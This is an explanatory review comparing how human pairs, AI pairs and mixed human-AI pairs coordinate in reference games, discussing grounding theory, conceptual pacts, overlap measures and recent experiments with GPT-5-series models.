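# How people and AI systems coordinate in shared tasks: human, AI and mixed pairs compared

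## What partner type means and how coordination is measured

Two partners coordinate when each adjusts their actions to the other's because the result depends on both. Psychologists have studied coordination between people for decades, often in conversation. Now that AI systems can hold a conversation, play a video game or work on a document, researchers run similar tasks with three kinds of pair: two people, two AI systems, or one of each. Mixed pairs often do worse than two people, and researchers have proposed competing explanations.

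In the 1980s, a pair of Stanford students coordinated well on a card-matching task. They sat on either side of an opaque screen, each with an identical set of twelve cards. Each card showed a tangram, a black figure built from seven simple geometric shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to lay out the same order. They did this six times, with a new order each time. In the first round, the director described one figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". In the second, the director said "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with the rising tone of a question. By the fourth round, the director called it just the ice skater, and kept that name through the sixth.

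In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) found the same shrinkage across the eight pairs they recorded. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and their speaking turns fell from 3.7 per figure to about one. The pairs remained accurate, with an error rate of 2%.

### What changes when an AI system replaces a person

In a reference game, one partner (the director) describes an item so that the other (the matcher) can pick it out. A same-type pair is two people or two AI systems, and a mixed pair is one of each. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a close copy of the Stanford task over text chat, with pictures of baskets instead of tangrams. They collected data from 32 pairs of people, 18 pairs of AI systems, 22 mixed pairs with a human director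 and an AI matcher, and 17 mixed pairs with an AI director and a human matcher.

Used loosely, "partner type" covers what a partner is, what the other partner is told about it, how it behaves, and which role it has. Replacing a person with a model can change all of these at once, so the mixed pairs may have done worse here for reasons other than one partner being a machine. To learn which factor matters, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the others constant.

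An AI partner is always a particular model with particular settings, so the results of each experiment are about the model it used, under the instructions it gave. Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off so that it would answer at roughly conversational speed. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, used the older GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting in October 2025, and gave it the same instructions as the human players plus some notes on format.

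Being told that a partner is a human or an AI can change how people treat it, even when nothing else differs. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024) tests this with a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players do well if both cooperate, but each can earn more by defecting while the other cooperates (here, 100 points instead of 70). The screen labelled each partner as a human or a bot, but the researchers chose the partner's moves at random under either label, so if people cooperate less with the bots, the bots' behaviour cannot be the reason. Labels may also matter in conversation. Corti and Gillespie (2016) found that people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed they were talking to an AI. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) cite this result as evidence that people's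 willingness matters as well as the system's design.

The opposite design keeps the partner's label fixed and changes its behaviour. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people worked in groups of three without knowing that a teammate might be an AI, and the AI members had either a supportive or a contrarian persona. *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024) had 1,152 people play games with language models designed to be cooperative, selfish or fair. The "machine penalty" is the drop in cooperation when people know that their partner is a machine. The fair model drew about as much cooperation as human partners did, even when people were fully informed that it was a machine, but the cooperative and selfish models did not. Researchers can also change behaviour through training. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve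 Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played the cooperative cooking game Overcooked with agents from six training methods, one episode with each.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) varies both how a partner is labelled and how it behaves. Three people and one bot paid into a common fund for ten rounds. The screen called the bot either a human or an AI, and its program gave everything, matched the previous round's average, or gave nothing, which makes six conditions. If the label has an effect of its own, groups facing the same program will behave differently under the two labels; if only the bot's behaviour matters, groups will differ only by program. Because the fourth player is always a bot, the experiment can't show whether a real person in that seat would change anything. To test that, researchers have to vary true and stated identity independently, which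 few have done.

Many experimenters withhold the partner's identity, but this doesn't always keep participants' beliefs about the partner the same across groups. Jones and colleagues told their players nothing and used the neutral word "partner", yet 83% of the people paired with GPT-5 concluded that their partner was an AI, compared with 12% of those paired with a person. Players could tell from the model's behaviour, so the two groups differed in what they believed about their partner as well as in who the partner was. In contrast, Jiang (2025) had people choose partners from a mixed group of humans and language-model bots, and when the bots' identity was hidden, participants mistook the behaviour of each for that of the other.

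One remedy is to ask participants what they think their partner is. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) did not tell participants what their partner was until the task was over, and measured their beliefs about it to estimate the effects of actual and perceived identity separately. That helps, but the beliefs were not randomly assigned. Participants who recognize an AI partner may have more experience with AI, or may have had a worse conversation, and either could affect the result.

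Role is the easiest of the four to overlook. A director must take the initiative and choose the words, while a matcher may only need to say "done". Zeng and colleagues kept each partner in one role for the whole game, which lets them compare human-led with AI-led mixed pairs. Jones and colleagues had partners swap roles on each of 50 rounds, so their overall figures for mixed pairs average the two arrangements.

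### Common ground, grounding and pacts

"The ice skater" worked because both students knew which figure it meant and each knew that the other knew. This is called common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share and know they share. That awareness is essential because even if two strangers both see a skater in the same figure, neither can safely say "the skater" until there is some sign that the other sees it too.

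Partners get that sign through grounding, the process of updating their common ground as they talk. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, describe it as coordination on process as well as content, in which a speaker needs evidence that the listener is attending, hearing and trying to understand. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs divide each reference into a presentation and an acceptance. The director presents a phrase, which the matcher can accept explicitly ("okay") or by letting the conversation move on. Otherwise, one of them has to repair, expand or replace the phrase, and the new version also needs to be accepted.

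In their transcripts, the matcher does much of this. One director called a figure the rabbit. The matcher answered only with a drawn-out "uh", so the director added that it was asleep, with ears and a head pointing down, and the matcher said okay. Another director described a person carrying something that looked like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked whether this was the guy pointing to the left, the director agreed, and in the next round the director used the matcher's description. The director named a figure and the matcher simply accepted it in 18% of placements in the first round and 84% in the last.

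Partners try to understand each other only "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's phrase. Someone who needs to find your house will check the address carefully, while someone who hears it in small talk at a party will not. A partner who checks too much also grounds poorly, because the extra checking takes effort and has no benefit.

That effort matters because, on this theory, partners try to keep down the total work the two of them do, a principle called least collaborative effort. On the older view, a speaker worked alone to find the shortest phrase that would single out the object. As the matcher places cards, fewer figures remain to confuse with the target, so such a speaker would need fewer words for the twelfth card than for the first, and the saving should be the same in every round. In the first round, directors used 4.6 fewer words with each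 successive card, but by the sixth they used only 0.4 fewer. Part of that difference must be a floor effect, since a director who is down to eight words has few left to drop. But relative to the average description, the decline per card still roughly halved, from 11% to 5%. By the sixth round, the wording depended less on which other figures were still unplaced and more on what the pair had already agreed.

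In *Conceptual pacts and lexical choice in conversation* (1996), Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called this kind of settlement a conceptual pact. It is a temporary agreement between partners to see an object in a certain way and name it accordingly. Brennan and Clark found that people in two different conversations had only about a 10% chance of choosing the same term for the same common object, while terms varied much less within one conversation. Pairs sometimes keep an agreed term even when a more efficient one is available, which brevity alone would not explain.

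A convention is wider and more durable than a pact. It is a rule of communication or play shared by a whole community, or by copies of one AI agent. English speakers have a convention that "skater" means someone who skates, while two students had a pact that it meant one particular figure. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, but usage varies, and Jones and colleagues mostly use "conventions" to mean agreements within one pair. The difference is especially easy to miss with AI pairs. Two copies of a model have the same training, so they may describe a basket in the same words the first time they see it. They would then appear to have a pact, although they had never needed to negotiate one.

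### Accuracy, words, turns and overlap

Researchers usually measure four things in a reference game. Accuracy is the share of items that the matcher picks or places correctly. It can be compared within an experiment but hardly across experiments, because choosing one tangram from ten is a different problem from putting twelve baskets in order. Researchers use the number of words and the number of turns to estimate effort. They use lexical overlap, the share of words that a pair reuses when it returns to the same item, to estimate agreement on a name. Outside language games, the measures depend on the task and include how much people contribute or how often they cooperate. Many experimenters also ask for ratings. In the Overcooked experiment, players rated each agent on whether it adapted to them and whether it got in their way.

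A pair can take fewer turns but use more words, so a measure of efficiency needs to include both. In Wang and colleagues' tangram game, pairs of GPT-5 agents took about two turns per correct guess, while human pairs averaged 2.56. But the agents used about 59 words and word fragments per turn, compared with about 7 for people.

Researchers calculate overlap in different ways. Let A be the content words in the previous description of an item and B the content words in the current one. Zeng and colleagues divide the number of shared words by the number of words in the current description, |A ∩ B| / |B|, and count repeated words separately. Jones and colleagues use Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both descriptions, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

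Say a director first writes "tall wicker basket, loop handles" and in the next round writes "loop handles basket". All three words in the second description also appear in the first, so the share of current words reused is 3/3, or 1. The two descriptions together contain five different words, and three appear in both, so the Jaccard similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Words that the director drops lower the Jaccard similarity but don't affect the share reused.

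The two measures differ more as descriptions get shorter. If a director uses 40 different words and then only 8 of them, the share reused is still 1, but Jaccard falls to 0.2. A director who repeats all 40 words every time scores 1 on both. The measures tend to agree (Zeng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between them), but they disagree most when pairs successfully shorten their descriptions, as the Stanford pairs did. Jaccard can therefore give a misleadingly high score to a pair that never shortens its descriptions.

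High overlap without shortening is weak evidence of a pact on either measure. Any two speakers who describe the same basket at length will both mention its handles, even if they have never met. A language model with the earlier messages in its context can also easily repeat their terms. *When conceptual pacts are broken* points out that even between people, repeated terms may come from simple precedent, an association between object and word, rather than an agreement. Zeng and colleagues' AI pairs reused at least 60% of their words from round to round, but their descriptions stayed long and their accuracy fell. Wang and colleagues apply a stronger test by comparing real partners' descriptions with descriptions taken from pairs that share no history.

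Shortening can also mislead, because an experimenter can ask for it. In their second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to keep its descriptions very short and to shorten them further as the game went on. Shortening is good evidence of a pact when it happens without such an instruction, the remaining words come from earlier descriptions, and the matcher still finds the right item.

### Four explanations for the trouble with mixed pairs

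One explanation is that language models do not ground. Zeng and colleagues think the models can confirm and repeat, but do not keep track of what they and a partner have already established. Jones and colleagues suggest instead that people and models see the task differently, so each can settle on names with its own kind but not with the other. For example, a person may see a dancer where a model describes triangles. A third possibility, from work on game-playing agents, is that AI partners have practised with the wrong partners, often copies of themselves, and have picked up habits that no person shares. The difference may also lie in how people treat machines. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that trust, cooperation and coordination fell when ChatGPT took over a partner's decisions, but not when people were unsure whether they faced a person or a model.

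## The view that language models do not build common ground

Zeng and colleagues concluded that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint of any ability to build common ground", even when its partner was a copy of itself. The model cooperated by confirming placements, repeating descriptions and answering questions, but it did so in much the same way whether or not its partner needed the help. Someone who has placed the rabbit basket correctly three times needs less description and checking than someone who has never seen it, and a partner who tracks common ground will treat the two differently.

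The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. What one partner says becomes common ground only when both have enough evidence that the other has understood and accepted it.
2. Partners who have common ground use it. They say less and check less about whatever they have settled, and they stay accurate.
3. Language models produce the phrases that people use for grounding, such as confirmations, but do not fit them to what this particular partner has already understood.
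4. So language models do not build common ground.
5. Grounding takes two, so a person cannot do it alone, and a mixed pair will do worse than two people.

The first step is standard grounding theory, and *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) summarizes it in similar terms. The second describes what pairs of people do, as in the Stanford card task. Most of the dispute is about the third step and what would count as evidence for it. The fact that models do not shorten their descriptions is inconclusive, because a model could track exactly what its partner understands and still write long messages, since typing doesn't tire it. Better evidence would be needless questions, mistakes about names the pair had already agreed on, or misunderstandings that the model fails to repair.

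### The basket experiment

Zeng and colleagues collected complete games from 103 people, who knew that their partner would be either a human or an AI but not which. Each pair had to put twelve baskets in order, which the matcher saw mixed with six others. Partners could type as many messages as they liked, and dots appeared on the screen while the other was typing. They played four rounds with the same twelve baskets, in a new order each time, and got feedback after each round. In all, 89 pairs produced 356 conversations.

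| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change in accuracy per round | Words and turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points | Fewest words; words and turns both fell |
| AI | AI | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points | About three times the words of human pairs; no fall |
| AI | Human | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points | About twice the words of human pairs, similar turns; no clear fall |
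| Human | AI | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) | Most words and most turns; turns fell somewhat |

Human pairs behaved much as the Stanford students had, despite typing instead of talking. Their accuracy rose above 90% by the last round while their descriptions got shorter. One pair finished in 28 minutes with only two errors, both in the first round. They settled on "scary rodent" for one basket, and some of the wording came from the matcher. Another pair had trouble telling two similar baskets apart and later called one of them "the one we worked hard on last time", a description that would be useless to anyone else.

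The AI pairs were more accurate than the human pairs at the start but less accurate by the end, when their accuracy was 77%. They used about 1,350 words in the first round and 1,380 in the fourth. Their descriptions of all twelve baskets contained a total of 446 content words in both the first round and the last.

When an AI director worked with a human matcher, accuracy fell steeply, and the trend implies roughly 40% by the fourth round. The directors kept changing their wording, so less and less of each description came from the one before, and their partners made more and more mistakes. The directors did shorten their descriptions after the first round, with an average decline per round about as large as in human pairs, so a pact would seem to be forming if judged by word count alone.

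Pairs with a human director and an AI matcher needed the most words and turns in every round. But the director's descriptions contained only about 100 more content words per round than those a human director gave to a human matcher, and they got shorter over the rounds. Much of the extra talk must therefore have gone into confirmations, questions and corrections.

### What went wrong in the conversations

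Human matchers usually answered a description with "done", "ok" or "got it". The AI matchers tended to repeat the whole description back, and in some sessions they ended every turn with a request for confirmation. In one conversation, a human director described a basket shaped like a rabbit facing the camera. The model placed it and asked whether it had little feet and a pink nose. In the second round, the director called it the front-facing rabbit with red eyes, and the model asked about the feet again, so the director added "with feet" in the third round. By the fourth, the director wrote only "the front facing rabbit with feet", but the model confirmed "the front-facing rabbit with red eyes and little feet".

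As grounding theory predicts, the director in that exchange adopted the partner's term and dropped details that no longer seemed necessary. The model kept adding them back. Only one other basket looked anything like this one, so there was little reason to keep checking.

A human matcher with an AI director had more trouble. The target was a deep, rounded basket with a dark handle, and another basket looked very similar. In the first two rounds, the matcher asked about the color of the band under the rim and whether it had a zigzag pattern, and eventually chose correctly. In the third round, when the same basket came up again, the director instead described a basket with a cat's face. In the fourth, it described a rectangular basket that the matcher had already placed. The matcher pointed out the problem by writing "that was already placed", but the director treated the message as an acceptance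 and replied that this was correct for the current position. Other human matchers asked questions at first and then seemed to give up.

Participants rated the model well below human partners on five-point scales for qualities such as capability, understanding and adaptability. Average ratings ranged from 4.25 to 4.88 for human partners and from 2.12 to 3.18 for the model. The lowest score came from human matchers, when asked whether the collaboration had improved over time. Participants also rated how human their partner seemed, from 0 to 100, and the averages were 77 for people and 13 for the model. Most people could evidently tell that their partner was a machine, so some of the low ratings may reflect what they think of machines, although the falling accuracy also gave them good reason to rate the model poorly.

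### Repair and clarification in other tasks

The misplaced baskets suggest that the model was bad at repair, but Zeng and colleagues had not yet analyzed repair systematically. *Communicating about Space* (Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) measured repair in a task called COSMIC. Two partners see the same room from different positions. One has a question that neither can answer alone, such as how many shelves the room contains, and they can exchange up to ten messages each. Human pairs answered 95% of the questions correctly, compared with 72% for the best model pairs, two copies of Gemini-3-Pro with reasoning on.

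To measure repair, the researchers gave another Gemini model each conversation, both views of the room and the correct answer. The model judged whether the pair had gone down a wrong path and, if so, whether they had recovered. They ran the judge twice and kept only the conversations where the two verdicts agreed. Human pairs recovered from 79% of their wrong paths, Gemini-3-Pro pairs from 28%, and pairs of the open model Qwen3-VL-32B from about 8%.

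The gap is large, but the repair rate partly measures accuracy, because the judge knew the right answer and a pair that ends with the wrong one can hardly count as having recovered. The human figure also probably rests on a few dozen conversations at most, because people got only about a dozen of their 250 questions wrong. Some of the models' difficulty was with spatial reasoning rather than communication. A single copy of Gemini-3-Flash that saw both views, and so didn't have to communicate, scored only 78%. Splitting the views between two copies, which then had to communicate, lowered the score by about ten points, to 68%.

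The researchers read 150 failed conversations from the Gemini-3-Pro pairs and found that 46% of the errors were failures to match objects across the two views. Sometimes both partners agreed that they were looking at the same object when they were not. In another case, both described the same white cabinet but decided that they were seeing two different ones. These errors are close to a lack of common ground, since the partners accepted each other's descriptions without establishing which objects they referred to.

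People often ask a question early to avoid having to repair a misunderstanding later, and models seem to do this less. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) counted grounding acts in logs from two chat services that used OpenAI models. Users asked for or offered clarification in 6% of their turns, and the models in 2%. Users also made 15.6 times as many follow-up requests as the models.

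These ratios, however, compare models with their users, who have a different job from an assistant. The same researchers analyzed conversations in which a person played the assistant, and those human assistants clarified in 2% of their turns too. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with models and 3% with human assistants. The models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. The tasks differed between the two sets of logs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that human assistants misunderstood less, or answered in smaller steps, and so didn't need to ask more often.

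The researchers' benchmark gives better evidence that models ask too little. It uses 1,740 opening requests from real logs, including many that no one could answer well without asking something first, such as "I need to remove a heart". GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and other models of that generation took the initiative in only about 2% of the cases that called for it. A small Llama model could ask well but could not identify when to. When the researchers used a separate predictor to tell it when to ask, its overall score rose to 54%, compared with an average of 23% for the unaided models.

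In an earlier experiment, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took real conversations and had GPT-3.5 write the next message in place of the teacher, counselor or persuader. In one, a student learning English said she was the leader of her class, like a president or mayor. The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 congratulated her and said that it was a big responsibility. On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a clarification, a follow-up question or a simple acknowledgment. The researchers also found that training on people's preferences between answers made such acts rarer, which suggests that this training is a source of the problem. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, so the result is better evidence of how the problem arose than of how large it is today.

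Even when a partner asks for clarification, a model may not provide it. In Poelitz and colleagues' experiment, 40 people worked with GPT-4.1 on puzzles in which one partner told the other where to place patterned pieces. One person placed a piece and asked "is that right?" The model replied that it could not see the person's progress and went on to the next piece without asking what the person had placed or where. Pairs did not solve more puzzles as they went along, and they clarified and repaired misunderstandings less without a shared view than with one. In earlier experiments, people had talked more to make up for not seeing each other's work.

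But more questions would not necessarily mean more understanding. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants read answers that contained errors, and the model asked some of them clarifying questions beforehand. Those participants were more likely than the others to agree with the faulty passage (66% against 57%) and less likely to notice the error (40% against 50%). The questions may have made it seem that the model had understood them. Counting grounding acts can therefore overstate or understate how much common ground there is.

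### Wrong order, misleading instructions and no reasoning

Part of the collapse with AI directors and human matchers may have little to do with grounding. After the first round, the AI director sometimes described baskets in the wrong order. If it skips the fourth basket, a matcher who understands every description and fills the next free slot each time will get the fourth placement and all the later ones wrong. The director has lost its place in the list rather than misjudged what its partner knows.

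Zeng and colleagues name the wrong order as one of two causes of the collapse, along with the lack of settled names, but do not estimate how much each contributed. The order errors probably distort the overlap figures as well. If the director describes a cat when the target is a bucket, the researchers compare that description with the previous round's description of the bucket and find little in common. Because the transcripts are public, other researchers could separate the two causes by scoring each placement against the basket that the director actually described.

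Order errors cannot explain the results for pairs in which a person was the director. In those pairs, the model only had to find what the person described, yet they still needed more words and turns than any other combination.

The prompt may explain the constant confirmations. Before each message, the AI matcher had to write down a question that would help it choose between similar baskets. If it saw only one plausible basket, it had to write a question confirming one of that basket's features. It was then told to put the question to the director "if needed". Zeng and colleagues reply that they had suggested confirming when necessary, and that the model did it even when it wasn't. That criticism is fair, but a partner who has to draft a question every time will probably ask more questions. When Zeng and colleagues tried a simpler prompt without the communication rules, accuracy still fell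 from 100% to 75%, though they ran this test at most twice.

More seriously, the instructions also told the model that feedback from previous rounds showed "DIFFERENT baskets", when the same baskets had returned in a different order. The warning was presumably meant to stop the model from reusing old position numbers, but taken literally, it gave the model no reason to reuse a name. The model also had only the text of earlier rounds. The researchers left out the pictures because a human player could no longer see them either, but a person can remember what "scary rodent" looked like.

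*Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026) corrected both problems. The team included researchers from the basket experiment and from Jones and colleagues' tangram experiment, in which AI pairs had become more accurate over time. They ran 40 games between copies of GPT-5.2 or copies of the newer GPT-5.5, restored the pictures from earlier rounds, and told the models that the same baskets would return and that useful names were worth keeping. Accuracy was now high throughout. It isn't clear which change mattered most, because the team made several together. But the falling accuracy of the original AI pairs is no longer good evidence that models cannot build common ground.

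When prompted to be "concise but informative", GPT-5.2 used an average of 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 used 710, and neither model shortened its descriptions much over five rounds. When told to use one or two words per basket in later rounds, GPT-5.5 used 76% fewer words. By the fifth round, its descriptions averaged under three words per basket, such as "rect picnic", and it placed 97.5% of the baskets correctly. GPT-5.2 also shortened its descriptions but was less accurate, at 92.5%.

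Zeng, Paige and colleagues take this to mean that the models were following an instruction rather than drawing on common ground. The models could be brief, but they did not infer from the game that brevity was now enough. However, the two prompts also differed in format, and the first still required the matcher to draft a question every time. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot attribute the whole difference to the instruction to be brief.

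People shorten their descriptions to save effort, but two copies of GPT-5.5 have no such reason to be brief unless someone tells them that long messages take effort. Long messages between models are therefore weaker evidence that they fail to build common ground than long messages from a model to a person, who has to read them.

Wang and colleagues partly answer this. Having no reason to be brief could explain why models write so much, but not why their wording is no closer to their own partner's than to a stranger's. They tested this by splicing together rounds from two different pairs who had described the same tangram at about the same stage of the game. Among people, about one turn in five contained wording that the real partners shared, and the odds of finding any were almost seven times higher in real pairs than in spliced ones. Among GPT-5 agents, 98% of turns contained shared wording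 in both real and spliced pairs. If the agents had formed pacts, real partners should have shared more wording than strangers did.

But the measure was already at 98% for strangers, so it had almost no room to rise for partners. The agents' turns were so long that almost any two would share some phrase, and a real pact could go unnoticed. When Wang and colleagues counted how much wording pairs reused, rather than whether they reused any, the real agent pairs scored slightly higher than the spliced ones in the middle of the game. So they found no good evidence of pacts, but they did not show that there were none.

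One objection to Zeng and colleagues' study is that they tested a model with its reasoning switched off. In their few follow-up runs with reasoning on, accuracy stayed between 83% and 100% without rising steadily. Wang and colleagues' agents had reasoning set to high, and it did not make them any briefer. Reasoning may well help a model keep its place and identify the right object. In COSMIC, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy at finding objects that both partners could see from 64% to 77%.

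*Beneath the Surface* (2026) tested models in a game that rewards hints only some players understand. Two copies of a model had read the same stories, and each knew which other player had read them. The stronger models used the stories to give clues that their partner would understand and the other players would not, although many clues were still too obvious. When the researchers did not tell the models which beliefs they shared, the models showed little sign of working it out during play. These results count against the strongest version of the third step, that models cannot use common ground at all, but support a narrower version, that they seldom infer from a conversation what they and their partner now share.

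If the narrower version of this view is right, a person could help by stating what the pair has already agreed, but they would then be doing the model's share of the grounding. Zeng, Paige and colleagues ran their corrected games without human players, so it is still unclear how much of the trouble in the original mixed pairs would disappear with the right pictures and instructions.

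## The view that people and models lack shared ways of seeing the task

Jones and colleagues had copies of GPT-5 play a tangram game with each other, and by their fourth pass through the figures, the copies chose the right one 99% of the time. Pairs of people also did well, and only the mixed pairs did badly. If people and models can each settle on names with their own kind, neither seems to lack the ability, and the trouble must come from pairing them. Jones and colleagues conclude that forming a pact about names is a property of the pair rather than of either partner.

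Jones and colleagues suggest that people and models may differ in their interpretive biases, which are tendencies to see a figure in a particular way and to expect certain words for it. Someone who sees human poses in tangrams can call one "the ice skater" and expect another person to understand, but a partner that sees a diamond on top of two triangles can't match that name to the figure. This is roughly like two people who speak different languages and can't talk to each other, although each can hold a conversation at home and neither has a defect.

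They introduce this explanation with a "perhaps", and it needs separate support. Mixed pairs could do worse than both human pairs and AI pairs for reasons unrelated to how the partners see the figures.

### The tangram experiment

The first experiment involved 109 students. Each pair had a grid of ten tangrams, all roughly human in shape. In each of 50 rounds, the director typed one description and the matcher, who could not ask questions first, picked a figure. Both partners then saw the target and the matcher's choice, and swapped roles. Every figure came up once in each block of ten rounds, so each pair described it five times. To help hide the partner's identity, the researchers made students paired with GPT-5 wait a random time before starting, as if the software were looking for another player.

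The matcher could not reply in this game, which ruled out most of the problems seen in the basket experiment, such as GPT-5 asking needless questions or mishandling a correction. Partners had to learn from the feedback and from each other's descriptions.

| | Two people | Two copies of GPT-5 | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the first block | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| Accuracy in the last block | 93% | 99% | About 70% |
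| Words per description in the first block | 20 | 58 | In between |
| Words per description in the last block | 6 | 56 | About 30 |
| Overlap with the previous description by the last block (Jaccard) | 0.43 | About twice the human figure | 0.30 |
| Descriptions by analogy | 68% | 5% | 24% |
| Geometric descriptions | 12% | 38% | 23% |
| Mixtures of the two | 13% | 57% | 52% |

Accuracy rose by about 16 points for mixed pairs and 12 for human pairs, but human pairs made fewer errors at the start and eliminated nearly two-thirds of them, compared with about a third for mixed pairs. Much of the final difference was present from the start, before any pair could have formed a pact. It doesn't explain why the AI pairs, which started as low as the mixed pairs, caught up with the human pairs by the second block (86% accuracy) while the mixed pairs never did.

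Jones and colleagues point to the kind of description each partner preferred. They had a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, sort the descriptions into analogies, such as "the ice skater", and geometric descriptions, which list shapes and their positions. An analogy can describe a whole figure in two or three words, but it only works if the partner sees the same likeness. Following a geometric description takes no imagination, but the description is long, and the matcher has to check it against ten figures built from the same seven pieces. In the mixed games, people often proposed a short name and GPT-5 did not adopt it.

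Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast in their own tangram game. People called one figure "the batman", while GPT-5 described it as a "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch". The crown is also an analogy, so GPT-5 can produce analogies, but it doesn't rely on them.

Directors also differed in how they responded to success. A sensible director keeps a description that worked and changes one that failed. Jones and colleagues compared each description with the pair's previous description of the same figure. They found more overlap after a success than after a failure in every combination of partners except GPT-5 directing a human matcher, where they found no clear difference. They think this may partly explain why mixed pairs did so badly.

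But GPT-5 had the same instructions in both kinds of game, so it had no reason to treat people differently. Something in the games must have caused the difference, though part of the difference may be an artefact of the measure. Since partners swapped roles every round, the previous description of a figure was often the person's. Suppose a person writes "leaping dancer", and GPT-5 next describes the figure in 40 different words, including both of those. The Jaccard similarity is 2/40, or 0.05, even though the model has reused the whole name. With scores that low, a real preference for successful names would be hard to detect.

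### A prompt for humanlike descriptions

People wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other, which suggests a simpler explanation than a lack of shared ways of seeing the task. A wordy partner may make people wordy, so names never get short enough for the pair to keep using them. Or the model may pick out much the same things as people but describe them in an unhelpful style.

Jones and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 142 people. They compared human pairs with two sets of mixed pairs, one using the original prompt and the other a "humanlike" prompt. The humanlike prompt told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and make them shorter as the game went on. A description might start as "leaping dancer" plus details about the figure's head, arms and legs, and end up as just "leaping dancer".

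The prompt had the intended effect on style. In mixed pairs, analogies now made up 53% of descriptions and geometric descriptions 12%, and messages were no longer than those between people. Pairs now reused more of their wording after a success than after a failure. Of the people paired with this version, 59% thought it was a person, compared with 12% for the original prompt and 84% for human partners.

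Accuracy also rose slightly (p = 0.04) but stayed far below that of human pairs. Overlap did not rise reliably and also stayed below the human level. So long messages cannot be the main reason mixed pairs fail. Believing that the partner is a machine doesn't explain the failure very well here either, since most people with the humanlike version didn't believe that.

Jones and colleagues infer that there are "deeper differences" between people and models. That is a lot to conclude from one prompt, especially one tuned only on AI pairs. The researchers watched copies of GPT-5 play each other and revised the prompt until the descriptions looked human and shortened at about the human rate. With the final version, AI pairs were brief, accurate and consistent, but people might have needed a different prompt. The researchers also had not registered the comparison in advance.

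A particular worry is that GPT-5 was told to shorten its descriptions over the game whether or not they were working, so it may have cut details that its partner still needed. Two people shorten a name once they have evidence that it works. A copy of GPT-5 with the earlier text in its context could cope with the cuts better than a person who had seen the full description once, ten rounds earlier. If this is what happened, the problem is grounding, not how the partners see the figures.

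Some evidence also suggests that the differences are not so deep. Jones and colleagues themselves cite an earlier experiment in which a model trained for both success and brevity formed short names that human listeners understood.

### How copies of GPT-5 succeed

The claim that failure belongs to the pair depends on AI pairs having the same ability that mixed pairs need. They may not.

After each round, GPT-5 gets feedback on which figure a description was for. If its copy sends nearly the same 58 words in the next block, GPT-5 can match the new text to the old and hardly needs to look at the figure. Jones and colleagues note that models may be able to recall earlier descriptions without error. This would explain why the AI pairs improved so suddenly after one block of feedback and didn't need to shorten their descriptions. The strategy would not work with a person, who can't memorize ten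 such paragraphs and keeps shortening the wording. On this reading, the model lacks a way to coordinate with a partner that changes its wording.

*Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four older open models could tell which of twelve figures people were describing in tangram games. With no history, the models were only slightly better than chance, but their accuracy rose to about 80% when they were given the text of the same game's earlier rounds, with the right answers. Rounds from other groups' games helped much less, with accuracy between 30% and 50%. Accuracy was also low when the researchers removed the earlier rounds about the figure being described. The models had evidently learned the group's name for each figure, but not much about how people see tangrams in general.

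That result partly supports the view, because the models were bad at guessing what people meant. But they could learn the names people used when given examples, so different biases need not stop a mixed pair from forming a pact. The mixed pairs in the GPT-5 experiment had fewer examples to learn from, because each person described a given figure only two or three times and the model described it in the other rounds.

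The results from Wang and colleagues' spliced pairs support part of this view. Copies of GPT-5 share strong habits of description, but they have these habits before the game starts rather than agreeing on them as they play.

The accuracy in the first block fits poorly with the other half of the view, that two copies of a model see the task alike. Two people understood each other's first descriptions 81% of the time, presumably because they saw similar things in the figures. If two copies of GPT-5 also see alike, they should have had the same advantage over mixed pairs, but they scored 56% and mixed pairs scored 54%. Jones and colleagues take the low start as evidence that the AI pairs built their names during the game. That seems right, but it also means that their shared biases gave them almost no help in understanding each other. A defender of the view could reply that the help came later,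 because a copy that sees a figure the same way each time will describe it the same way each time. That is possible, but the advantage would then come from consistency rather than mutual understanding.

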